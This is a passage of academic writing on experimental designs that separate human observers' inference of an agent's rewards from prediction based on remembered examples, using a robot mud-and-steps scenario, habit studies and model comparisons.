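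Any test of reward inference faces a formal problem. Suppose one observer always expects the agent to do what it did in the most similar remembered situation. A second observer infers a reward function that gives the agent 1 point for exactly that action and 0 for any other. The two observers will make the same predictions in every situation. A test can therefore count against reward inference only if we limit the rewards that the observer considers, for example to weighted sums of mud and steps.

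The title of Schachner and Carey's paper suggests that people might recode an action when they can't explain an intentional movement in any other way. The control infants in the jumping-circle experiments, who had seen only needless jumps, provide a rough test. If they had taken jumping to be the circle's goal, the straight path should have surprised them, but they didn't look longer at it. This is evidence against recoding in infants, though it is a single null result.

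### Tests that still separate the strategies

The observer in the earlier example has seen one 2-step detour and thinks every mud penalty from 2 to 20 is equally likely. The step penalty is for battery use. Three changes would lead to different predictions.

| Change | Expects the same again | Infers the objective |
|---|---|---|
| New layout, where going round takes 16 extra steps | detour | 0.22 chance of a detour |
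| Same map, but a heavy load makes each step use eight times as much battery | detour | 0.22 chance of a detour |
| Same map, but the robot now earns points for crossing mud | detour | no detour |

The most common of these tests is to change the layout, as Ibs and colleagues did with maps. If people predict the new route correctly, they aren't simply copying the old one, but they may be interpolating between remembered routes.

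The heavy load separates inference of the objective from interpolation between remembered examples. The map looks exactly like the remembered one, so an observer who compares layouts, however carefully, will expect another detour. An observer who infers the objective will work out that the detour now uses as much battery as 16 ordinary steps. The examples must not include a loaded robot, or the observer could remember what it did. The observer should also be told that the robot knows about the load, because otherwise they may expect it to take the detour out of habit. Lee and colleagues' skateboard task comes close to this test, since the skateboard changes the penalty for later moves, but its demonstrations included the skateboard.

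The test of reversing the incentive while keeping the map the same comes from research on habits in animals. Gershman and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then paired the food with illness away from the lever. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but extensively trained rats continued. In the mud example, an observer who knows about the new incentive should expect the robot to go straight through the mud. A correct prediction would show that the observer can plan from a reward they were told about, but not that they infer rewards from behaviour. The observer could also predict correctly by expecting the opposite of what they remember.

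In research on people's own habits, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions can look like habits if an experimenter fails to make an outcome less valuable. Similarly, observers who don't believe that the robot now wants mud will appear to be relying on remembered examples, so the experimenter should ask them what the robot earns. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) reports that tests that change the value of an outcome give different results from tests that change the required response. Observers might likewise pass the test with the new incentive but fail the one with the heavy load.

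Another approach is to change what people remember. With the three maps where going round takes 2, 4 and 14 extra steps, an exemplar model in which similarity falls by a factor of $e^{-0.25}$ per step of difference gives a 0.49 chance of a detour on the 10-step map. If people see the 2-step detour five times instead of once, this rises to 0.71. The repeats don't narrow the range of possible penalties, so exact reward inference still gives 0.40. A less exact observer might change their prediction slightly, but by much less than the exemplar model does.

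The experimenter could also test people's memory by showing them old and new maps and asking which they have seen and what the robot did on those. If people who have forgotten the examples predict as well as people who remember them, they must have learned something more general from the examples. Good memory alone is weak evidence that people predict by comparing with examples, since they can remember examples they don't use. It would be stronger evidence if a person who misremembered an example also made the matching mistake in the prediction. Lage and colleagues couldn't have run this memory test, because their examples stayed on the screen.

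### Explanations and model fits

Gershman and colleagues' results show that asking people how they made a prediction may reveal little, even though it seems more direct than any of these tests. After the commuter ignored the shortcut, participants wrote down why they thought he had done so. The researchers counted an answer as a habit explanation if it contained a word such as "always", "usual" or "familiar". By this measure, 43% of answers were habit explanations after two trips and 57% after eight. But someone could write "he always goes that way" because they think the commuter has a habit, because they think he likes the route, or because they are just repeating what they saw.

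Giving people fixed options doesn't solve the problem. In the door-knob story, 41 people chose between three explanations for why the man turned the knob the wrong way. When his knobs at home turned the other way, nine people still chose the explanation that he was used to turning knobs like this, which contradicted the story.

Comparing how well two models fit one set of predictions avoids these problems, but one model may fit better because of its measure of similarity or its list of features rather than the strategy it represents. For example, an exemplar model that compares only the class of situation, as Huang's did, can fit worse than a reward-inference model, while one that compares the right quantity can match it exactly, as in the interpolation example.

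A researcher could make the comparison fairer by asking one group of people how similar the situations are and using their judgements to set the exemplar model's similarities. The model would then have to predict, without further adjustment, how a new group responds to the heavy load and the repeated examples. Reward inference would need the same restrictions, with its features and the range of possible weights fixed in advance.
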